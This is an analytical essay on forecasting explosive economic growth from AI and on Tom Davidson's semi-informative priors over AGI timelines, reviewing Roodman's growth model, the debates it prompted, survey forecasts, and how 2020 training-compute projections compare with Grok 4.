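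Roodman hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. The fitted B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and starting from output in 2019, the chance that output never explodes is still only about 1 in 10^69. The median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. The date depends on the data used to fit the model.

| Data used to fit the model | B | Median year of explosion |
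|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with early output revised down | 0.49 | 2050 |
| The same, with early output revised up | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, yearly values after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| The preferred series, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
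| World population from 10,000 BCE | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Roodman tested whether recent growth fits the pattern by refitting the model at each date using only earlier data, simulating the next value, and recording the real value's percentile among the simulations. If the model were right, the real values would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four values since 1990 were all low. The model underestimated the speed of the industrial revolution and failed to predict how steady growth has been since.

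Recent growth has been well below the rate the equation implies. Leaving out the random shocks, an economy with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 must have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year, and from that rate the same equation reaches infinity around 2068. In the table, the median explosion was in 2031 with data up to 2000, and adding 19 more years of data moved it to 2047. By 2025 the preferred fit requires growth of more than 8%, far above the actual rate.

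Roodman treated the model's infinite output in 2047 as a sign, rather than a forecast. He thought the model leaves out something that matters when growth is fast, such as the time innovations take to spread or the limited flow of energy from the sun. In a version where growth uses up natural resources, the explosion turns into a collapse. He concluded that the long record suggests instability, in either direction, and that AI was the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, though he attached no probability to it.

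### Steady acceleration or separate jumps

Roodman's curve treats the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small fluctuations in one long acceleration. Garfinkel (2020) argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that a single transition fits the data at least as well. On this reading, growth was slow for most of history, rose over the few centuries around the industrial revolution, and then levelled off. A single rise of this kind gives much less reason to expect another than a long acceleration would.

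Garfinkel's main complaint was about data quality. The claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming came from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted the growth equation to population data ending in 1700, B came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero, the value at which growth does not accelerate.

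Roodman relied on the same atlas as Kremer for early population, so his series has the same weakness. His checks with higher and lower early output don't remove it, because they move every early value in the same direction. The real errors probably vary from one date to the next, and such errors can create or hide an acceleration.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted in a comment on Garfinkel's post that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show much. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700, the same rate over the 10,000 years before year 1 would have multiplied it 13,000 times. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between year 1 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it about 100 times over those 10,000 years, which is plausible without any acceleration. An error of 50% in the population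 for year 1 could therefore change whether the data imply that growth accelerated.

Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration because a model with three separate periods of constant growth fits the relatively good data since 1500 badly, even though its extra parameters should help it fit better. Garfinkel answered that he didn't expect a messy transition to look like constant growth on either side of a sharp break. He also thought that farming and industrial societies differ too much for one equation to cover both, since farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy and had almost no organised research. Christiano objected that a long list of differences makes a sudden jump less likely, unless something explains why they all changed together.

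In another comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman noted that growth reaches infinity whenever B is above zero, so evidence against Kremer's B of 1 does not rule out his own estimate of 0.55. He granted that growth may come in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that the episodes are over, but added that growth in jumps doesn't imply a calmer future. The economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 modelled history as a series of ever faster growth modes, had predicted another in which output doubles within days or weeks.

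The existing data can't settle this argument. *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, a blog that had used the accelerating pattern in its own case about AI, calls the fit reasonable though ambiguous. Garfinkel's objection does weaken the long record as a base rate, because it leaves a forecaster with perhaps one jump since 10,000 BCE, and the rate then depends on how they count time. One jump in 12,000 years gives a chance of about 0.7% of another in the next 80. But output has doubled about 15 times in that period, and at 3% growth it would double more than three times in 80 years. One jump in 15 doublings therefore gives a chance of about 20%. Ord's prior also rose when he counted time in lifetimes instead of years.

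### Davidson's case for AI as the missing ingredient

Tom Davidson, whose post on Laplace's rule is discussed above, continued Roodman's work at Open Philanthropy. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a probability of about 80% that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, defining it as AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30% a year. Davidson asked whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss such a high probability. To find out, he considered how likely explosive growth was by 2100, defining it as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year.

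Davidson compared two readings of the past. In the standard story, income per person in the leading economies continues to grow by about 2% a year, and the world economy grows slightly faster. In the explosive growth story, the acceleration of the past 10,000 years resumes. He gave the standard story more weight for the near future, because its data are recent and reliable, and gave the long record more weight for later periods. He also described an ignorance story for people who trust neither: growth has risen a great deal before and nobody fully understands why, so nobody should rule out another rise.

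The strongest objection to the explosive story is more than a century of steady growth, which Roodman's model would not lead a reader to expect. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson notes that the model gives a 50% chance of 30% growth by 2043. He attributes the mismatch to the demographic transition. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. After that, people in richer countries began having fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output raised incomes without increasing the population, and the feedback ended. Models built on this theory predict the acceleration before 1900 and its end soon afterwards.

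The theory also implies that growth will slow without AI. Keeping incomes rising at a constant rate has taken ever more researchers, and the United Nations expects population growth to fall this century. Davidson thought it about 75% likely that population growth explains the steady economic growth of the past century. His starting forecast for a world without advanced AI is therefore growth below the recent trend.

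Advanced AI could restore the feedback loop. Davidson imagines that Google announces robots able to do any human job at lower cost. Companies could then use their output to build more workers, much as extra food once let farmers raise more children. The robots would produce more output and more ideas, which would allow companies to build still more robots. When he put this assumption into standard growth models, including ones that economists had designed to explain steady growth, most of them produced explosive growth with plausible parameter values.

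He acknowledged several obstacles:

- Some essential task may resist automation, perhaps because people want a human to do it, and could then hold back everything else.
- Regulation, mining, transport and slow physical experiments might cap growth. He put the chance that some bottleneck prevents 30% growth at less than 50%, and said he had spent little time on it.
- The economist William Nordhaus had looked for early signs of explosive growth in the economy and found none. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about 20 years.

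He gave less weight to the objection that 30% growth is far outside anything on record, because growth of 0.3% in 1400 and of 3% in 1900 had also been unprecedented. This reply relies on early data that Garfinkel distrusts, though the rise in growth since 1500 is well established.

Davidson's final estimate is a product:

chance of sufficiently advanced AI in time (over 30%) × chance that it leads to explosive growth (over 1/3) = over 10%.

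Davidson used round inputs and presented them as lower limits. For the probability that AI arrives by 2080, he cited Cotra's 70% and a survey of AI researchers that gave about 30% or 60%, depending on the wording of the question. His own estimate from comparable technologies, in a separate report, was 15%. Multiplying these by a one-third chance of explosive growth if AI arrives gives results from 5% to 23%.

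The size of this adjustment depends on the base rate. Davidson cites a survey in which experts expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and every one of them was 90% confident that the average would stay below 5%. Read loosely, these answers allow up to a 9% chance of explosive growth, and moving from 9% to 10% takes almost no evidence. Davidson thought the experts actually meant far less than 1%. Moving from 1% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 11, and moving from 0.1% to 10% takes 111. The survey is a shaky starting point because the organisers showed the experts only twentieth-century growth rates and did not ask about explosive growth. They asked about average growth, which could be only about 5% even if seventy years of 2% growth were followed by ten years of 30%.

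Davidson's figure is a large downward revision from the other base rate. In Roodman's model, explosive growth by 2100 is almost certain. If a forecaster treats that as 99%, moving to 10% requires evidence about 900 times more likely if explosive growth is not coming than if it is. Davidson's evidence is the slow growth since 1900 and a good explanation for it. It counts strongly against simply extending the curve, but provides little information about what would happen if AI replaced workers.

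The historical record thus serves mainly to support the theory that more workers and more ideas once made growth accelerate. Kremer offered some independent evidence by comparing five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their initial populations, which would happen by chance once in 120 tries. But Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate. A forecaster who starts from Roodman's dates and then moves them earlier because AI restores the feedback between workers and ideas uses the same history twice.

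### Even odds from growth theory

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI moved much further from the recent trend. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%, which excludes a rapid recovery from a disaster. Because their estimate requires both automation and the growth that follows, it implies at least about a 50% chance of explosive growth once the automation has happened, compared with Davidson's conditional figure of "more than a third".

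Their case relies much more on theory than on the long historical curve. They model an economy in which AI workers count as capital, so investment can increase every input. Growth accelerates if β + r is greater than 1, where β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%, and r is the percentage by which technology improves when research spending rises by 1%. Copying every factory and AI worker should double output, which would make β equal to 1. Economists who measured how much harder new ideas are becoming to find estimated r at about 0.32 for the United States. Growth would therefore accelerate even if β were only 0.7.

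A further calculation leaves out technological progress. Matching the human brain's computation would take about 10 to the 15th power operations per second by one estimate, which costs about $15,000 per AI worker at 2023 hardware prices. In the model, the economy then grows by more than 30% a year if it invests at least 20% of its output, a normal investment rate for a Western country. The result is sensitive to the brain estimate. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast, which is impossible. A tenfold fall in hardware prices would offset the extra computation.

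They also argued that rapid automation could cause explosive growth in output, even if only temporarily. They weighed nine objections to these arguments, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and a preference for human-made goods. They thought that regulation could prevent explosive growth but would need lasting global coordination, and that many of the other objections had not been quantified. Even so, they warned against confidence in their estimate because it extends economic models far beyond tested conditions.

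In growth models, AI that can replace people in nearly every task leads to explosive growth, but the models largely share the assumption that produces this result, so ten of them are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Moving from Davidson's 10% to 50% takes a likelihood ratio of 9, yet the theoretical arguments in the two works overlap heavily. The estimates differ mostly because of judgements about how soon AI will automate most work and how much bottlenecks will matter.

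### Economists' forecasts in 2026

Most economists' forecasts stay close to the recent trend. The working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title, the respondents included 69 academic economists, 52 AI company employees and AI policy researchers, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public.

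The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares this with the usual forecasts by government agencies and private firms, which are 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term. The adjustment is therefore small, between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, even though the average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030 (InvestmentNews, *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, 2026).

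The survey's respondents also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) gives their forecast as growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, and roughly 10 million fewer jobs. At 3.5%, an economy doubles in about 20 years. The respondents therefore doubt that even very capable AI would produce anything close to explosive growth, so they would still disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu if both sides agreed on when such AI will arrive.

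Part of the gap may come from the scenario, in which AI outperforms people at many tasks but leaves others to human workers. In Davidson's account, those remaining tasks can hold growth back. The 3.5% figure is also a typical forecast, so a respondent could expect 3.5% growth and still give a 10% chance to explosive growth. Davidson raised the same objection to the earlier survey. A direct question about growth above 30%, in a world where AI can do every job, would show how much of the gap reflects actual disagreement.

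## Davidson's 2021 prior on the arrival of AGI

Davidson's estimate of explosive growth used several figures for the chance that advanced AI arrives in time. The lowest, 15% by 2080, came from his March 2021 report, in which he tried to forecast AGI using almost no information about AI itself.

Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference and the usual date for the start of AI research. Once a year this person hears how many people are working on AI, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. The reader must then decide what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires that the programs do the work at no greater cost than a human.

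Davidson focused on the end of 2036, which makes his forecast easy to compare with an earlier one by Holden Karnofsky. In 2016, as chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that he saw more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. Davidson's central estimate is about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a later guide to the report, gives about 2044 as the year the chance reaches 10%.

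### The four inputs

After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a quick estimate of 1/66 for the chance of AGI in 2021 and 1 − 65/81, or about 20%, for the chance by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this number because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Under this rule, people at the Dartmouth conference would have expected AGI within ten years with 91% probability. A lower chance for the first trial also lowers the forecast for 2036. The early probabilities also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

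He kept the structure of Laplace's rule but let the user set four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first unit of effort produces AGI. He writes it as 1/N.
- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate.
- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition says what one unit of effort is, such as a year of research.

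Each trial has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. After n failures, the expected chance that the next trial succeeds is

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v).

Setting N = 2 and v = 1 gives Laplace's rule, which starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The first-trial probability is the share of the imaginary observations that are successes, so a probability of 1/300 with one virtual success means starting with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures.

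That is the central setting in Davidson's report when a trial is a calendar year. After 64 failures the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364, and the chance of no AGI that year is 363/364. By 2036 there would have been 79 failures, and the chance of no AGI in that final year is 378/379. Multiplying the sixteen yearly figures gives 363/379, since everything in between cancels, and

1 − 363/379 = 4.2%.

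With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of AGI within the first N − 1 trials is exactly 50%. A first-trial probability of 1/300 therefore implies a 50% chance that AGI takes more than 299 years from 1956, and about a 25% chance that it takes less than a century. These statements are much easier to judge than a probability for a single year. The table shows how the forecast depends on the first-trial probability, with yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success.

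| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 64 failures | Chance within the first 100 years of effort | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/66 | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 1/114 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 1/3,064 | 3.2% | 0.52% |

At the bottom of the table, the forecast is almost proportional to the first-trial probability. No other input can change the forecast as much, so the report's conclusions depend mostly on how Davidson chose 1/300.

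### Four reference classes

He took the number from four reference classes, and rated each for how much it says about AGI.

Davidson considers the most informative reference class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 past achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. AI research is a serious field and AGI has been one of its central aims from the beginning, so he thinks it unreasonable to give the field less than about a 3% chance of success in its first hundred years. That yields a lower bound of 1/3,000. An optimistic reading gives an even chance within 50 years, or 1/50. Because the list contains only successes, he made a conservative estimate of 25% within 100 years, or 1/300.

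The second class consists of the transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020. It provides a check on the method, which would be wrong if it predicted several revolutions a decade when applied to all of these projects. Davidson supposes that there are ten such projects and that the expected number of successes in a ten-year period is below 0.5, which keeps the first-trial probability below 1/100. An expected number below 0.25 keeps it below 1/300. He puts very little weight on the exact figures.

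A third class contains technological developments that transformed work and society. AGI would be one of them, so the chance of AGI in a given year should be lower than the chance of any such development. Davidson assumes that two have occurred, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an upper bound of 1/130 on the annual chance of AGI. He finds this class somewhat informative, though history may contain no development on the scale of AGI.

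The last class is a set of notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts had found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. This class has the best data of the four but the least obvious connection to AGI, and Davidson calls it the least informative.

Davidson combined the classes informally into a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a single best estimate of "~1/300, perhaps higher". He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction.

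Davidson's central estimate of a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036 is low among the figures he derived. The conjectures alone would give 6.4%, and the upper bound from transformative developments would allow 7.7%. Taking the 75-year median at face value gives a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a forecast of about 10%. The central estimate depends mainly on the discount for selection in the first reference class, and no data determine the size of that discount. Measuring it would require a list of the goals that scientists have set in their fields, including those they never reached. Davidson names this as a task for future research.

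Reviewers of the report suggested other reference classes. One was the hardest ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. Another was the time from the first idea of a machine to a working one, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. Classes like these would probably lower the estimate, but Davidson says he isn't sure what numbers they would produce.

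### Virtual successes and the starting date

The other two inputs to the yearly version matter much less. If someone starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and then sees a hundred years of failure, their estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson chose the number of virtual successes by considering which of these responses seems sensible. A century of failure has about a 37% chance if the yearly chance is 1/100, so it is mildly surprising and should lower the estimate by a moderate amount. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

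The starting date could be 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, or around 2000, when $1 billion could first buy roughly the processing power of a human brain. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these dates give forecasts of 4.1% and 4.8%. A sceptic might instead start in 5000 BC, arguing that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. Counting every year since then as a failed trial cuts the forecast to 0.22%.

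Davidson responds that a year in the 1990s was a better opportunity to build AGI than a year in the Bronze Age. He weighted each year by world population, by economic growth, or by growth in French income per person as a stand-in for technological progress. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as between 139 and 220 trials instead of nearly 7,000, and the forecast is about 3%. How time is counted matters less here than it did for Ord's prior, because the first-trial probability is already low.

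### Counting research effort

Calendar years measure effort crudely when the number of researchers is growing quickly, so Davidson's second version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He chose a percentage because research tends to have diminishing returns, and because his uncertainty about how much work AGI needs covers several orders of magnitude. Under this definition, a field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of trials every year, and one that grows faster has more.

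Davidson assumed that the yearly estimate of 1/300 is right for a field growing at a typical rate. He took the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers between 1930 and 2014. For AI he used 11%, because the AI Index, a yearly compilation of statistics on the field, found that the number of peer-reviewed papers had grown about that fast over two decades.

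At 11% growth, each year brings about as many 1% increases as 2.5 years of typical growth, so the 64 years of failure count as roughly 159 typical years and the sixteen years to 2036 as roughly 40. The chance of AGI by 2036 becomes 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The forecast only doubles, even though trials come 2.5 times as often, because faster growth also means that more attempts have already failed.

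The move from 4.2% to 8% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2. Fast growth in a field reasonably justifies a change of that size, but the figure is uncertain. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of the number of researchers, and Davidson's other sources had growth rates between 3% and 21%, which produce forecasts from 3.2% to 11%. If the typical field grows at 8.6%, the top of the range for individual fields, the forecast is 5.1%. Davidson also warns that the adjustment is valid only if the original 1/300 did not already allow for unusually fast growth.

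### Counting training compute

The third version counts training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. A trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop a system. Davidson took OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as the record in 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $4.6 million. He assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and that spending on the largest training run would reach either $100 million or $100 billion. The record would then rise about 2,000-fold or about 2 million-fold in sixteen years, so many trials would occur in a short period. The next section compares such assumptions with what happened.

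This version needs its own first-trial probability, and Davidson tried four ways of setting it.

The first starts from the research version and converts between research and compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that period, so one doubling of research seemed equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

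Two others use biology. Davidson's colleague Joe Carlsmith gave a median estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain, which comes to 10^24 over the first thirty years of life. If AGI is 50% likely by the time a training run matches that figure, the forecast is 12%. The other forecast assumes that AGI is 50% likely only when a run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Davidson paired this much higher figure with a late start. He supposed that developers would have to run an AGI for at least two weeks to test it, so nothing below 10^21 operations counts as a failed attempt. That gives 18%.

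The last method replaces the trials with probability spread evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude of computation from 10^21 to 10^41. It reserves a 20% chance that AGI needs more computation than evolution used, which leaves 80%, or 4% for each order of magnitude. GPT-3 had already passed 2.7 of them without producing AGI, which raises the chance for each remaining one to about 4.5%. With $100 million of spending, the record passes another 3.3 by 2036, which gives a 15% chance of AGI. With $100 billion, it passes another 6.3, which gives 28%. The average of the two is 22%.

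Davidson weighted the four equally and arrived at 15%, with a range of 2% to 25%. He does not literally believe the biological hypotheses, and admits that they depart from the spirit of a report that is supposed to ignore how AGI might work. They also account for much of the result, since the exchange-rate method alone gives about 10%. Going from the yearly 4.2% to 15% multiplies the odds by about 4, and part of that increase comes from guesses about brains and evolution that the person in isolation would not have heard.

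### Combining the versions

Davidson gave each of the three versions a weight, then used Bayesian updating to revise the weights according to how probable each version made the absence of AGI up to 2020. Statisticians call a set of weights over rival models a hyperprior.

Suppose two forecasters use yearly trials, one starting at a 1/10 chance of AGI and the other at 1/100, and seem equally credible in 1956. The first gives about a 12% chance of reaching 2020 without AGI and the second about 61%, so after 2020 their weights shift from 50% each to 17% and 83%. This lowers the combined forecast for AGI by 2036 from 13% to 10%. The revision hardly matters when the versions give similar chances of reaching 2020 without AGI. With equal initial weights on the central yearly and research versions, it lowers the forecast from 6.1% to 5.9%.

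Davidson also gives some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. If he starts with 20% on impossibility and the rest on a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises to 23% by 2020, lowering the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. If the first-trial probability is 1/10 instead, the weight on impossibility rises to 67%. Davidson considers this implausible and takes it as a further reason to prefer low first-trial probabilities. In his central case he starts with 10% on impossibility, partly to cover the view that AGI is so hard that a century of effort has a negligible chance of reaching it.

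| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (yearly) | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later |
| Weight on yearly trials | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

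Davidson gives the central result as 7.5% in one place and 8% in others, and says that digits beyond the first mean little. He set the weights by intuition. The low and high columns use cautious or bold values for several inputs at once, so he regards both as fairly extreme.

### What the failures show

In Davidson's framework, the failure to build AGI so far only slightly lowers the forecast of someone who started with a low probability, though people often cite it as a reason to think AGI is far off. A forecaster who started with a yearly chance of 1/300 in 1956 already gave an 82% chance to seeing no AGI by 2020. If they kept the yearly chance at 1/300 despite the failures, their forecast for AGI by 2036 would be 5.2%. Taking the failures into account lowers it to 4.2%.

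The failures lower the forecast much more when the first-trial probability is high. At a first-trial probability of 1/50, the forecast would be 28% if the failures were ignored, and counting them lowers it to 12%. With yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success, the probability of AGI by 2036 can't exceed about 20%, however high the first-trial probability is.

Decades of failure are therefore not enough on their own to justify a very low forecast. To reach 1% by 2036 in the yearly version, a person must have thought in 1956 that AGI had only an even chance of arriving within about 1,500 years. That may be a defensible opinion, but it needs an explanation of why the task looked so hard at the outset. A very low forecast could also rest on direct evidence that current systems are far from AGI, which the framework leaves out.

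Davidson shows how to add a little of that evidence. Readers who thought in 2021 that existing systems were too limited to become AGI within five years could count the years through 2025 as failures in advance. The central forecast for 2036 then drops from 8.0% to 4.6%. The drop is large mainly because five of the sixteen years are gone. In the yearly version, that alone lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 2.9%. The combined forecast falls by a larger proportion, and its two figures imply that about 3.6 of its original 8 percentage points came from the first five years. Davidson acknowledges that the framework's near-term probabilities are too high for this reason. Now that 2025 is over, 4.6% is the better figure to use, if the report's other inputs stay the same.

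### The reviews and the meaning of a trial

Before publication, the report went to outside academics: Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, and the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who wrote a joint review.

In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson takes up the objection that research is nothing like a series of independent attempts with a constant chance of success, because each year builds on the one before. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, yet the central setting gives that year a higher chance than any later one. It is also hard to say what a "first trial" is, because no researcher ever made a single self-contained attempt at AGI, and a trial could as easily last a month as a year.

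Davidson keeps the choice of trial length from affecting the forecast by fixing the probability of AGI over a longer period. If the chance of AGI in the first twenty years of effort is held at 10%, switching from yearly to monthly trials gives more trials, each with a smaller chance of success, and the forecast stays the same. The first-trial probability then follows from an assumption about decades of effort.

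The simple model is unrealistic in its early years, so Davidson offers an alternative in which AGI requires several separate achievements, each of unknown difficulty. The yearly chance of AGI starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. With the chance of success in the first hundred years held constant, the forecast for AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. He also simulated a version in which the achievements must come in order, and after fifty years its yearly chance was within a factor of two of the simple model's.

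These results assume we don't know how many achievements remain. If three independent ones are still missing after 64 years, even Laplace's optimistic starting point gives each a 20% chance of being completed by 2036, so the chance of completing all three is only 0.8%. Davidson gives this calculation but excludes it from his estimate because it requires a judgement about the state of AI. He also doubts that the missing achievements would be fully independent. Still, a reader who is confident that several unrelated achievements are missing has good reason to estimate a probability well below 8%.

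Davidson's broadest defence, in the report's twelfth appendix, doesn't rely on the idea of trials. Each choice of inputs produces a probability distribution over the total time, research or compute that AGI will take, so he starts from such a distribution and asks whether a different shape would change the answer. He compares three shapes that all give a first-year probability of 1/300. His own gives 4.2% by 2036, one with a constant yearly chance gives 5.2%, and one that spreads probability evenly over the years gives 5.3%. He argues that any reasonable curve expressing the same ignorance would change the answer by at most a factor of two, but concedes that the argument isn't conclusive.

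The defence succeeds on the question of shape, but the main difficulty remains because the forecast still depends on a judgement such as "25% in the first hundred years". Someone who chooses 10% instead gets a yearly-trial forecast of about 1.6%, and the reference classes are too weak to show whether 10% or 25% is right.

Another complaint in the reviews was that one probability can't express this kind of uncertainty. A person may give 50% to heads both for a coin they know is fair and for a coin they know nothing about. The number of virtual successes captures part of the difference between these cases, since it determines how far a run of failures moves the estimate. But a reader who sees only the final 8% doesn't have that information, and the range of 1% to 18% conveys the uncertainty better.

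Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts an ideal mathematical paper, whose introduction states every assumption, with papers where "key assumptions are scattered throughout the paper". This criticism fits Davidson's report, because a reader who wants to know why the answer is 8% has to follow the argument from the list of 11 achievements to the growth of published papers, then to an image-recognition result and an estimate of evolution's computation. Davidson published an online tool with the final report that lets readers enter their own inputs, which makes it much easier to see how the answer depends on each one.

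### Evidence left out by design

The framework excludes all evidence about what AI systems can do and how they work, including performance trends, estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, and comparisons between AI systems and the brain. It also excludes theoretical limits on computation and AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive. Davidson wanted to give people a starting point before they look at such evidence. The main exception to these exclusions is the compute version's use of biological hypotheses.

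A smaller problem is hindsight. Nobody in 1956 could have known that AI would become a serious, lasting scientific field, but the most important reference class depends on it. Davidson accepts this and supposes that someone tells the isolated person that the field will last.

The exclusions also mean that the framework responds poorly to changes in the goal. A slightly easier or harder definition of AGI would probably leave Davidson's judgements about reference classes, and therefore the forecast, unchanged. The framework can't incorporate a deadline either. If someone is confident that AGI will arrive before a certain amount of compute has been used, the distribution's long tail forces most of the probability towards the start, and Davidson recommends a different distribution for that case.

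Davidson briefly says whether the evidence his prior omits supported higher or lower probabilities in 2021. The gap between existing systems and AGI was a reason for lower probabilities over the next few years. Surveys of AI researchers gave higher probabilities than his for the coming decades, and Cotra's estimate, based on the computation needed to train a transformative system, was slightly higher too. Economic history gave reasons to adjust in both directions. He does not use this evidence to calculate a revised probability.

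## What the 2020 and 2021 forecasts assumed about training compute, and what happened

The compute version of Davidson's prior includes a forecast of how large the biggest training run would be by 2036. Davidson called spending of $100 million conservative, because spending on the largest runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, and GPT-3's cost was already within a factor of about 20 of that sum. He called $100 billion aggressive, and thought developers would spend that much only if earlier systems had brought good returns. His final calculation used $1 billion.

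### Training runs since 2020

In the conservative case, spending rises about 22-fold and each dollar buys 100 times as much computation, so the largest training run in 2036 uses about 2,200 times GPT-3's compute, or 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, was trained with nearly that much, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Largest training run | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
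|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | $4.6 million | 1 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | 1,700 |
| Conservative case, 2036 | 6.5 × 10^26 | $100 million | 2,200 |
| Central case, 2036 | 6.5 × 10^27 | $1 billion | 22,000 |
| Aggressive case, 2036 | 6.5 × 10^29 | $100 billion | 2.2 million |

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training Grok 4 from the rental price of the chips, and again from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity. Both methods gave $490 million, nearly five times Davidson's conservative figure for 2036 and about half his central one. If the growth Davidson forecast had come at a constant rate over the sixteen years, the largest training run by 2025 would have used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the conservative case and 3 × 10^25 in the aggressive case. Grok 4 used about 150 times the conservative amount and 17 times the aggressive one.

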